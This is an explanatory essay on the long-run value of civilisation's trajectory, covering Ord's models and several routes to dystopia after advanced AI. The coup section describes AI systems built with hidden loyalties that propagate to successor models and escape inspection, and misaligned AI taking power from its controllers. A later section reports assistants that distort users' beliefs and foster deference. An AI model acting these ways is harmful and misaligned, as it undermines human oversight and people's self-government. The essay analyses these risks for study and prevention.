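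The value of a civilisation's future could be spread very unevenly over time. If a civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time. If each new place then provides a constant stream of value, the value produced each year also grows with the cube of time, and the running total grows with the fourth power. The first half of this history would contain one sixteenth of its value, and the first tenth would contain one ten-thousandth. Ord points out that if each place held a fixed stock of resources instead, the value produced each year would grow closer to the square of time, and the first half would contain an eighth of the total.

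A civilisation's best plan might be to store energy and use most of it much later, because some computations use less energy when the universe is colder. An observer who arrived during the saving period could mistake an excellent trajectory for permanent poverty.

These arguments assume that people or their descendants will be able to settle space, and that a larger civilisation is more valuable at any given time. Someone who cares only about the average quality of life at each time has less reason to think that the later period matters more per year. There is also a political danger that rulers could defend almost any hardship by claiming it will benefit the distant future, since nobody alive could check whether it did.

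### Four ways to change the curve

If the value of the future is the area under a curve, we can estimate how much a change to the curve is worth. Ord does this for four idealised changes. Let v₀ be the curve's level now, v₁ its level at the end, v̄ its average level, and T the number of years the future lasts. The total value is then v̄ × T.

An advancement moves the whole future earlier by some number of years, d. If progress advances by one year, humanity reaches every later level a year sooner. If humanity's end date stays fixed, perhaps because an asteroid will arrive at a set time, civilisation in effect skips a year at today's level and adds one at the final level:

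value of an advancement ≈ (v₁ − v₀) × d

But progress might also bring the end closer. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Discovering everything a year earlier would then bring extinction a year earlier. Civilisation would skip a year at today's level without adding one at the end, so the value would be about −v₀ × d. Because we know so little about which model is right, Ord suggests either studying further how progress affects the timing of extinction or favouring some kinds of progress over others, to change humanity's direction and not only its pace.

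A speed-up compresses the future by a factor g. With a 1 per cent speed-up, g is 1.01, and humanity achieves in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. For a small speed-up with a fixed end date:

value of a speed-up ≈ (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × T

This is positive only if the final level is higher than the average. If the end date comes proportionally earlier, humanity spends less time at every level, and the value becomes −v̄ × (1 − 1/g) × T.

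A gain raises the level by a fixed amount, h, at every later date. For example, saving a species from extinction would be a gain if its value depended only on how long it survived:

value of a gain = h × T

An enhancement multiplies the level at every later date by a factor g. Better moral understanding might do this, if it led people to make better use of whatever resources they had:

value of an enhancement = (g − 1) × v̄ × T

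Each change has a harmful opposite. Ord calls the opposite of an enhancement a diminution. Replacing the thriving world with the comfortable tyranny would be an enormous diminution, reducing the value of the future from 65 to 5.

To show how the changes scale, we apply them to an invented future whose level rises in a straight line from 10 to 90 over 1,000 years and then ends. Its average level is 50, so its total value is 50,000. The table compares it with a future that makes the same rise over 10,000 years, and with one that lasts 1,000 years but rises from 10 to 990, so that its average is ten times higher. The results are rounded.

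| Change | Original future | Ten times as long | Ten times the average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year, fixed end | 80 | 80 | 980 |
| Advancement of 1 year, earlier end | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent, fixed end | 400 | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent, earlier end | −500 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Gain of 1 unit a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Enhancement of 1 per cent | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

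The value of an advancement with a fixed end scales with how much higher the final level is than today's, but not with how long the future lasts. A gain's value scales with duration instead of height. The value of speed-ups, enhancements and a higher chance of survival scales with both. The table doesn't show which change is best in practice, because a permanent gain of one unit might be much harder to achieve than a one-year advancement.

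We can sometimes compare two changes without knowing how long the future will last. The values of gains and enhancements are both proportional to that duration, T, so T cancels out when we compare them. A 1 per cent enhancement is better than a gain of less than 1 per cent of the average level.

A permanent change must also be one that nobody would have made later. Most scientific discoveries fail this condition, as Edison's light bulb does, because someone else would eventually have made them. Agriculture sped up human progress enormously, but people developed it independently in at least five parts of the world, so developing it earlier in one of them may have been closer to an advancement than to a speed-up. Ord thinks the phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a true speed-up, because people invented it only once. Enhancements must meet the same condition, and they are most likely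 to last if they come just before a lock-in that would otherwise have preserved something worse.

However, a permanent change isn't always the best one. Suppose that humanity's level will peak and then slowly decline as the stars burn out. Advancing progress until the peak would be valuable, but staying ahead of schedule afterwards would only bring the decline forward, so the ideal advancement would end at the peak. Someone who knew only the final state couldn't work this out.

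### Does the shape of history matter in itself?

Ord's method assumes that we can assign value to particular times and add it up. This works for several theories of value but excludes others, such as the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. It also means that the order of events makes no difference to the total, so a world that rises from 10 to 90 over 1,000 years has the same value as one that falls from 90 to 10 over the same period.

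Many people would prefer the first world, and some philosophers think that how a civilisation reaches a given level can matter in itself. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989), a response to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, proposes basing our concern for future generations on a commitment to the human future as a vast shared project. The project includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just and peaceful society, particular artistic and cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren.

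Adams objects that "quality of life" focuses too much on experiences at particular moments and too little on how people arrive at them. He compares human history to a person's life. We care about how pleasant each moment is, but also about the shape of our lives and how our future connects with our past. He thinks the shape of human history is likewise of interest beyond the quality of life at any one time.

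Suppose a government destroys every record of the past and raises a new generation to start again. The new people are just as happy as their parents and build an equally rich and free society. A curve that tracks only how well people's lives are going at each date need not change. On Adams's view, something of great importance has still been lost, because nobody is continuing what earlier generations began.

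Adams does not claim that a rising curve is always better than a falling one, nor does he say how to weigh continuity against happiness. For most of the rest of the paper, he sets his own view aside and discusses Parfit's puzzles in Parfit's terms. Loyalty to past projects could make people too reluctant to abandon bad ones, although Adams counts the hope for a better society as part of the project.

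Adams also doubts that we can rank futures as better or worse overall when they contain entirely different people living in very different conditions. If he is right, the trajectory still matters, but the area under a curve may be a poor way to measure it.

### When the final state is nearly everything

The path matters much less if civilisation soon reaches a condition it will never leave. Suppose two civilisations start at 10 units of value a year and later jump permanently to 100, one after 50 years and the other after 450. Both last for a million years. The slower one loses 400 × 90 = 36,000 units, which is less than 0.04 per cent of the total. Raising the permanent level from 100 to 101 would add nearly a million units, so the final level matters far more here than how soon it arrives.

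We have some reasons to expect a stable final state. Bostrom thinks a civilisation that reaches technological maturity in good condition may be very unlikely to lose its prospects later. It could spread across many planets, so no local disaster would destroy it. It would also have few dangerous technologies left to discover and be much better at foreseeing threats. Lock-in could also make a bad state permanent, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might all become locked in during this century.

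A civilisation could also be drawn towards the same condition from many different starting points. One view described in the discussion of *Past and future trajectory changes* is that the long run has only two such equilibria, extinction and utopia. If so, the path would matter only if it affected which of the two humanity reached. But one commenter there believes there are many other equilibria, almost all with close to zero value compared with the best possible future. Neither view comes with much evidence, and they lead to very different estimates of how good survival would be.

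The case for thinking in terms of final states is therefore strong if we have good reason to expect one. But over such long periods, a civilisation's level must be almost exactly constant to count as steady. Suppose a civilisation at level 100 declines by one part in a million each year. The people living in it would never notice, and historians might struggle to detect the decline over a thousand years. After a million years, the level would be about 37. Over ten million years, the civilisation would produce in total only about a tenth of the value of one that stayed at 100.

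Institutions can also stay the same while the quality of life changes. A society whose constitution nobody can amend might grow steadily wiser or steadily more cruel, so showing that a regime will last forever does not by itself show that its value will stay constant.

The value of a stable outcome can be counted either when people secure it or when they enjoy it. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a discussion of his chapter, Ord considers a stable utopia that humanity sets up in 100 years. One could credit almost all of its value to its founding, but Ord's curve records the value when people enjoy it. The first method helps identify the most important decisions, and the second helps check whether the utopia lasts.

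In Ord's terms, a steady state is one kind of trajectory, in which the curve has become flat. If the flat part is long enough, its height is close to the average level of the whole future, so multiplying that height by the duration gives nearly the total value. People who expect continued growth, decline or repeated upheaval can't use this simpler calculation and need the whole curve.

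## How could a transition avoid disaster and still end in a dystopia?

The value of a surviving civilisation could decline, or level off far below what was possible, for several reasons. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power and keep it. People might gradually lose their influence because economies, states and cultures no longer need them. Competition might erode the things people value, even though nobody wants it to. People might learn to be content with very little, or live well themselves while mistreating vast numbers of digital minds.

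Much AI safety research tries to prevent misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. Solving that problem would not rule out these dystopias, because a perfectly obedient AI would also follow bad instructions.

| Route to dystopia | Who ends up with power | Does it need misaligned AI? | Does it count as survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing power with obedient AI | One person or a small group | No | Yes, if the rulers keep control of their AI |
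| Losing influence gradually | AI-run institutions, or the few people who own them | Disputed | Borderline |
| Losing what people value through competition | Nobody in particular | No | Yes, if people keep control through the transition |
| Learning to be content with less | Rulers, companies or nobody in particular | No | Yes, unless people hand over control for good |
| Mistreating digital minds | Humans, perhaps in a democracy | No | Yes |

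### Seizing power with obedient AI

A dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and everyone else to go to work, and all of them can refuse. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by replacing soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal to one person. The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace human soldiers.

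AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader. Suppose a president, as commander-in-chief, insists that new military robots obey presidential orders. A rival power is arming quickly, so the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point, but if the president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

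The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually the company would supply some of these systems to the army. Military inspectors might not detect the loyalty, particularly if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

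A group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could seize power without loyal systems inside the army, by hacking the army's robots or secretly building its own. It wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening. Elected leaders might seize power without robots, by using AI to find gaps in the constitution, spread propaganda and monitor their opponents.

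Developers sometimes have good reasons to restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. It launched a model of the same class for general use in June. Forethought points out that a delay of a few months would matter much more if AI were rapidly improving itself.

After a successful coup, the rulers could replace even their allies. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the work. If the coup happened in the country with the best AI, its leaders might come to dominate the rest of the world. Daily life would then depend almost entirely on what the rulers wanted. They might keep their subjects comfortable, but they would no longer need them to be healthy, educated or even alive. Forethought warns that such concentrated power could lead to atrocities.

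A worldwide dictatorship that relied on AI could last much longer than past dictatorships. Most dictatorships eventually end, although the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. They end because rulers die, allies defect, soldiers refuse to shoot or foreign armies invade. AI soldiers and officials would not defect if their loyalty held, and a regime that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies. A ruler could also instruct AI systems to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Past dictatorships are therefore poor evidence of how long such a regime would last. It might still end if its rulers quarrelled or changed their minds, or if its AI systems failed, but its subjects could do very little to hasten that.

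A coup of this kind doesn't need misaligned AI, and AI that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to the plotters. The coup counts as survival if the AI stays obedient. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the plotters may succeed at first and then lose power to their own systems, which would be an existential catastrophe because control would pass permanently to AI.

Developers could try to build AI that refuses to take part. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law, checking them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier could subvert the whole army. But it is hard to specify when an AI system should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what is legal. A robot that refuses a disputed order is then in effect taking sides, and commanders may not want robots that do that.

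### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In its scenario, companies replace workers, and later managers, with AI because it is cheaper and better. People can then no longer pressure their employers by refusing to work. States collect taxes from automated companies and defend themselves with automated armies, so they have less reason to look after their citizens. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch. In the past, a culture that killed its members or made them unproductive tended to die out, but an economy that no longer needs human workers removes that check.

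These losses could reinforce one another. Citizens who have nothing to offer the state find it harder to defend their property, and losing that property makes it harder for them to influence the state. If most of what they read describes handing decisions to AI as sensible and modern, they may not try very hard to do either.

People could lose power gradually, with no tyrant to overthrow, and notice very little change. Elections, courts and shareholders' meetings could all continue. A minister might sign a law that AI drafted, on AI advice, to solve a problem that AI identified. She could refuse, but she might not understand the law well enough to know whether she should, and a country whose ministers often refused could fall behind its rivals.

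Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that everyone would lose power in this way. People would stop earning wages, but some would own the companies, chips and robots, and aligned AI could invest on their behalf. All income would still go to humans if AI systems owned nothing, and governments could tax any money the systems did earn. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, but in human hands. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI systems to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

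This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but it isn't much comfort to people outside the ruling few. Their property is only as secure as the state that protects it. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, but if they could no longer earn a wage, losing their property could leave them with nothing. And a warning helps only people who can act on it. An AI adviser might correctly tell a citizen that only a complete reform of government would help, but have no lawful way to bring it about.

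People at the top might also keep only the appearance of power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. A ministry's AI systems could likewise serve the ministry while its minister became a figurehead. However, the British example only partly supports the idea of a gradual loss, because the monarchy lost much of its power through violent struggle. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up their powers more quietly.

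Davidson also sets out the best case he can find for the theory. It begins with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they spend some resources on projects that are worthless to humans. People who tolerate this get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the belief that the AI systems have a right to their projects. Each gains a larger share of what humans still control, but that total shrinks. If worthless projects absorbed 1 per cent of the remainder every year, half would be gone in 69 years. But Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people would have millions of AI systems working to fix it.

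Whether people could gradually lose influence without misaligned AI depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its owner wants, aligned AI could serve a company perfectly while the company did nothing for most people. If it means that AI protects the long-term interests of humanity as a whole, AI that helped disempower humanity would be misaligned by definition.

Another objection is that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. Fear of losing power to AI could cause an upheaval well before AI was advanced enough to take it, just as a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. That is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But resistance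 might not succeed, and an upheaval could give a would-be dictator an opportunity.

Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Researchers in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, think people should prepare now. Their view has some merit, because the longer people wait, the less power they may have to respond.

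Gradual loss of influence is a borderline case of survival because it is often unclear whether AI or a few humans have gained the control that most people have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts living people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. If AI systems make the important decisions and no human can ever overrule them, humanity meets both conditions and has not survived in the narrow sense, however many people are alive and well. If a few owners can still overrule the AI, humans have kept control and the outcome counts as survival with a low value.

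A society is harder to classify if its ministers and directors have the right to overrule the AI but never could in practice, because they depend on it to find out what is going on. Timing also matters, because the narrow sense covers only what happens during the transition. If human influence took two centuries to disappear, the transition might have ended by then.

### Losing what people value through competition

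Competition could ruin the future even if no person or AI system took control of it. Bostrom describes this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Evolution spreads whatever reproduces best, which need not be what anyone finds valuable. Humans enjoy music, jokes and friendship because, in our ancestors' circumstances, such tastes helped them have descendants or did little harm. In other circumstances, the same tastes might use up time and resources without helping anyone reproduce.

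If human minds could run on computers, copying one might take only minutes, so the most productive minds could multiply within days instead of generations. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the winners work all the time and never do anything for its own sake. In another, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, until nobody is conscious.

Small differences in growth rates can have large effects over time. Suppose a leisurely society spends part of its income on art, holidays and long childhoods, and grows by 4 per cent a year. A driven society spends nothing on them and grows by 5 per cent. If the driven society begins with a thousandth of the world's wealth, it will own half after about 720 years and 99.9 per cent after about 1,440. The leisurely society's wealth still doubles about every 18 years, which may be fine while both societies have room to grow. But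 once land or energy runs short, the driven society can outbid the leisurely one for almost everything.

A dystopia can persist although almost nobody wants it, because people can't coordinate a change. For example, a firm wins a contract by cutting its employees' leisure, and its rivals do the same to keep up. No firm ends up with an advantage, but all their employees have less leisure. People living in this dystopia might feel constant pressure with nobody to blame. Later inhabitants might not feel pressure at all, because the minds that multiplied would be those that never wanted to rest.

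Competition hasn't been this destructive so far. Many people work shorter hours than their great-grandparents did, and cheerful, creative workers are often more productive than exhausted ones. Davidson also questions how strong the pressure would be, since governments can regulate companies, only a few states lead in AI, and truthful AI could help rivals reach agreements. These are good reasons not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But workers won shorter hours in economies that needed their labor, where they could bargain, strike and vote. They would have much less bargaining power if they had to compete with software that runs around the clock.

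Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could reliably prevent this kind of decline in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, strong enough to stop anyone from challenging it. It might be a democratic world government that taxed or banned the most ruthless competitors. But it could also be a dictatorship, or become one through a coup, since an institution that can control competition everywhere is an obvious target.

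Misaligned AI could speed all this up, but competition doesn't depend on it. If every company's AI faithfully tries to beat the other companies, the competition only becomes fiercer. The outcome counts as survival as long as people, or the minds that descend from them, stay in control throughout the transition. If software that feels nothing replaced the last conscious mind ten thousand years later, that wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense, because it would come long after the transition, but it might be just as bad.

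### Learning to be content with less

A dystopia is especially secure if the people living in it don't want to change it. Philosophers and economists call desires that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive preferences". The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. He stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, without having learned anything about how they taste.

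People who have always had little may stop noticing what they lack. The economist Amartya Sen saw a sign of this in a health survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Among widowers near Calcutta, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although Indian widows tended to be especially deprived.

AI could be designed to make people accept a dystopia. A comfortable tyranny might give every child an AI tutor and companion that gently discouraged certain questions, and it would then need hardly any police. This could also happen by accident. Companies train AI assistants partly on what users like, and users often like agreement and relief from hard decisions. Their tastes and habits could then adapt to the assistants that please them.

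Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used automated tools to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, and some who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

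More worryingly, users seemed to like these conversations, giving those with a moderate or severe risk of harm a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Such conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the people who send feedback may have changed. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm in individual conversations, so the study can't show whether anyone's preferences changed over the years. The high ratings may also mean that many people simply want to defer to someone else.

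A mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows how deference could build up. The AI in the model can only talk, and the person is free to ignore it. But each time the person follows its advice, its later advice carries more weight. As an invented example, suppose AI advice determines a tenth of what someone does, and this share grows by a tenth of itself every year. It passes one half after 17 years and reaches 98 per cent after 24, with no sudden change that the person would notice as a loss. The model doesn't show whether real people drift like this.

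If people end up happy, a classical utilitarian may say that nothing has gone wrong. The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give us any experiences we liked. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. We could instead measure well-being by whether people get what they want, but then we have to decide which wants count. The tyranny's subjects want what they have, but they would have wanted a great deal more if nobody had interfered with them.

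Parents and teachers shape everyone's preferences, so interference can't be the whole problem. Adaptation isn't always bad either. Many disabled people rate their own lives more highly than outsiders expect, and the outsiders are often wrong. It seems to matter more who shapes people's preferences, for whose benefit, and whether people can learn about other ways of living and change their minds. The Bengali widows might have answered differently if they had seen how healthy people could be. A regime that shaped its subjects' preferences on purpose would keep them from seeing such alternatives.

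AI that does what people ask wouldn't necessarily warn them, because they might ask it not to. In Davidson's scenario, people increasingly choose AI systems that play down bad news, and they dismiss anyone who prefers franker ones. This kind of dystopia could therefore arise without misalignment. Life would be pleasant, surveys would show that people were satisfied, and nobody would campaign for reform. It would count as survival unless people became so content that they permanently handed control to AI.

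### Mistreating digital minds

Humans could also flourish while digital minds suffer. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer, whether designed from scratch or copied from a human brain. Nobody knows whether such minds could suffer. If they could, the number of victims might grow very quickly, because people could copy digital minds as easily as any other software, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

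People could mistreat digital minds without meaning to be cruel. Suppose a company creates digital minds to do its work without knowing whether they feel anything. Finding out would be expensive, and treating them well might cost even more. Customers complain when the minds talk about being unhappy, so the company trains them not to. That hides the most obvious evidence of any suffering without relieving it. A few decades later, the whole economy depends on these minds, and anyone who wants to free them has to persuade everyone else to become poorer. Factory farming is a partial precedent. People kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, although many of those who eat them would rather the animals didn't suffer.

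Vast suffering could also come about in other ways. Bostrom has warned that an AI system trying to predict people's behaviour might simulate them in so much detail that the simulated people could suffer. A sadistic dictator could create minds to torture, and rival powers could threaten to do so as blackmail. Settlers could take wild animals to other planets, where many of the animals might lead short and painful lives.

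A future in which humans live well could still be bad overall if it contained enough digital minds whose lives were slightly worse than nothing. Suppose that 10 billion people each have a life worth 1 unit, and that 10 trillion digital minds each have a life worth −0.01. The human lives add up to 10 billion units and the digital lives to −100 billion, for a total of −90 billion. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that the digital minds could feel anything, their expected suffering would cancel out all the good in the human lives. People who refuse to add up lives in this way could still object to prosperity that depends on so much misery.

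To the people in charge, this society might look like the thriving world. They could have free elections, a lively press and very little crime. The digital minds couldn't vote, strike or leave, and might be unable even to say that anything was wrong. Their owners could end the mistreatment but would have a strong financial reason not to believe it was happening.

Giving digital minds rights could also go wrong. If they feel nothing, people would be making sacrifices that benefit no one. If every copy had a vote, someone could win an election by copying a supporter a billion times, so humans could lose their influence through a careless attempt to protect digital minds. It might be safer to wait until people understand digital minds better before creating any that could suffer, but companies that waited could lose business to companies that didn't.

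Making AI obedient would not solve this problem, because the obedient systems could be the ones suffering. Humanity could survive and keep control of its AI, and the future could still have negative value.

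## Could a rich, free and peaceful future still fall far short?

A surviving civilisation could avoid every dystopia described so far and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, and MacAskill make the fullest case for this in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025). They use "eutopia" for a future nearly as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach. They argue that very few futures qualify, even among those that would seem wonderful to us.

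Their main example is a future they call common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people are alive, on Earth or beyond it, and all are very happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others and to choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

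This is much like the thriving world of the earlier examples, which scored 65 out of 100. Many readers may find that a little low, but on some of the moral views discussed below, it would score far below 1.

### What the scores mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, so that only one future in ten thousand would be better. They give it a value of 1 and near-term extinction a value of 0. They score any other future by finding an equally good gamble between those two. For example, if having common-sense utopia for certain is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction, common-sense utopia is worth 0.7.

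A eutopia is a future worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future is one worth at least 0.5, though these thresholds are only for convenience. A future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

This definition makes the claim much bolder than it first sounds. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their own intuition strongly favours the guarantee, which would put common-sense utopia above 0.1, but they conclude that this intuition is wrong.

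The method also assumes that we can compare any two prospects and that our comparisons obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. People who doubt, as Adams does, that we can rank very different futures can't use these scores. People who give special weight to certainty can't use them either, because doing so violates one of the axioms.

### Moral catastrophes, past and present

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid ranks based on birth. Forethought attributes these arrangements to people's moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and adds that even the victims often didn't recognize the arrangements as wrong. People today may be overlooking wrongs too. The suffering of farmed animals alone may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent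 centuries.

People who don't care about farmed animals usually see some other catastrophe in the world. Many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists point to extreme inequality and alienated workers. They can all agree that the world has lost much of its possible value, although they disagree about why.

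*The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay by a member of Forethought's staff, argues that no society in history has been close to the best it could have been, so we shouldn't expect a future society to come close unless something specific pushes it that way.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because common-sense utopia has already solved many of the problems on the list. It has no war or poverty, and its animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves note in a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* that someone whose life is good apart from severe chronic pain may be far from an ideal life today, but could come close to one as soon as doctors find a cure. Perhaps wealth and technology could likewise bring humanity close to an ideal future.

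History supports the narrower conclusion that people can live alongside a terrible wrong for centuries without noticing it. People's complaints about the world also conflict. A strict religious conservative and a socialist would fix it in incompatible ways, and each might see the other's paradise as a disaster, so at most one of them can be right about what an ideal future contains.

### How common-sense utopia could lose most of its value

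Moorhouse and MacAskill look for faults that could remain in a society where everyone is rich and gets most of what they want for themselves. The most obvious is that the society might be too small. If additional happy lives make a future better, a civilisation that filled the galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than one that stayed in the solar system. But the people of common-sense utopia would gain nothing from expanding, and the people who would have been born if it had expanded would not exist to object.

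However, a larger population isn't better on every view. Suppose that a fixed stock of resources could support either 1 billion people with lives worth 100 each, or 100 billion people with lives worth 4 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the small population is worth 100 billion and the large one 400 billion. On a critical-level view, each life counts for its value minus some positive level. If that level is 5, the small population is worth 95 billion and the large one −100 billion, which is worse than having no people at all.

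Digital minds raise similar problems, even if none of them suffer. They might enjoy their lives but be much worse off than they could have been, because their owners designed them for work. Forethought also considers that owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if the being is happy and likes its job. If switching off a digital mind amounts to killing it, a society that ran billions of them for one task each and then switched them off would be killing billions. But giving digital minds full voting rights could take away humans' influence, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard that as an almost total loss.

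People who disagree about whether the comfortable tyranny's subjects live well would also disagree about how good this future is. Hedonists count only conscious experiences, objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference-satisfactionists ask whether people get what they want. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, because money, health and education help people on all three. Their implications could differ greatly for a civilisation that can design new minds.

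Such a civilisation might fill its worlds with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who never learn, choose or grow. A hedonist could call that the best possible future, while an objective-list theorist might think it lacked almost everything of value. If the civilisation instead chose lives full of friendship, struggle and discovery, the hedonist would see a tragic waste of resources that could have supported far more bliss.

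Then someone has to decide who gets the rest of the universe. If settlers may keep whatever they reach first, a few of the fastest and greediest could own nearly all of it. If everyone alive at the time gets an equal share and can't easily trade, much of it will go to people who waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space untouched as a permanent nature reserve, which other people would see as giving up almost everything worth having.

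Forethought lists many more possible mistakes. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might create vast numbers of identical lives when variety was part of what mattered. Or it might be impatient. Suppose people discount future value by 2 per cent a year, and they can gain 1 unit of value next year by giving up half a unit every year, starting in 200 years. At that discount rate, the loss is worth less than half a unit today, so they accept. Over a million years, they lose about 500,000 units.

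Nobody has to accept every item on this list. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which answers are correct, and some of the mistakes are mutually exclusive. They argue that there is often no safe choice, meaning one that would lead to a great future on most reasonable moral views. Even a society that avoids deciding how large its population should be will have a population of some size.

They also suggest why great futures seem closer than they are. People often believe their lives would be nearly perfect if they had a better job or a bigger house, then they get it and want something else. We may be making the same mistake about civilisation. This is a reason to distrust our first impressions of common-sense utopia, but wanting more after a success doesn't show that the success was small. Someone can move from a slum to a comfortable house, start wanting a garden, and still have gained most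 of what a home can offer.

### Multiplying the factors

A single mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's overall value comes from multiplying its scores on different aspects rather than adding them. A future might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five aspects but only 0.03 on a sixth, perhaps the treatment of digital minds. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

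Forethought turns this into a simple model. The value of the future is the product of N factors, each of which is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

value = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

expected value = (1/2)^N

With five factors, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03, although each factor still averages 0.5. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The essay defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64. A mostly-great future therefore needs a value of at least 0.32, half of that, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach it.

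The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the result when one assumption is changed at a time, still with five factors. The best feasible future is again the one at the 99.99th percentile, and a mostly-great future is one worth at least half as much.

| How the five factors combine | Expected value | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
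| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all equal to one another | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Multiplied, independent, one factor between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.4% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The model's most important assumption is that the five factors multiply. If we average them instead, most futures become mostly great. Multiplying the factors already assumes that value is fragile, so the model can illustrate what that would mean but can't show that it's true.

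Moorhouse and MacAskill use examples from ordinary life to support the idea that the aspects of a good future multiply together. Wealth is distributed roughly as if many separate advantages multiplied together, and severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. Some aspects of the future, such as consciousness, probably do work this way, since it is hard to see what good a large and varied civilisation would be if nobody in it were conscious. Others, such as variety, seem less decisive. A happy, free society whose members were all rather alike would be missing something, but few people would call it worthless.

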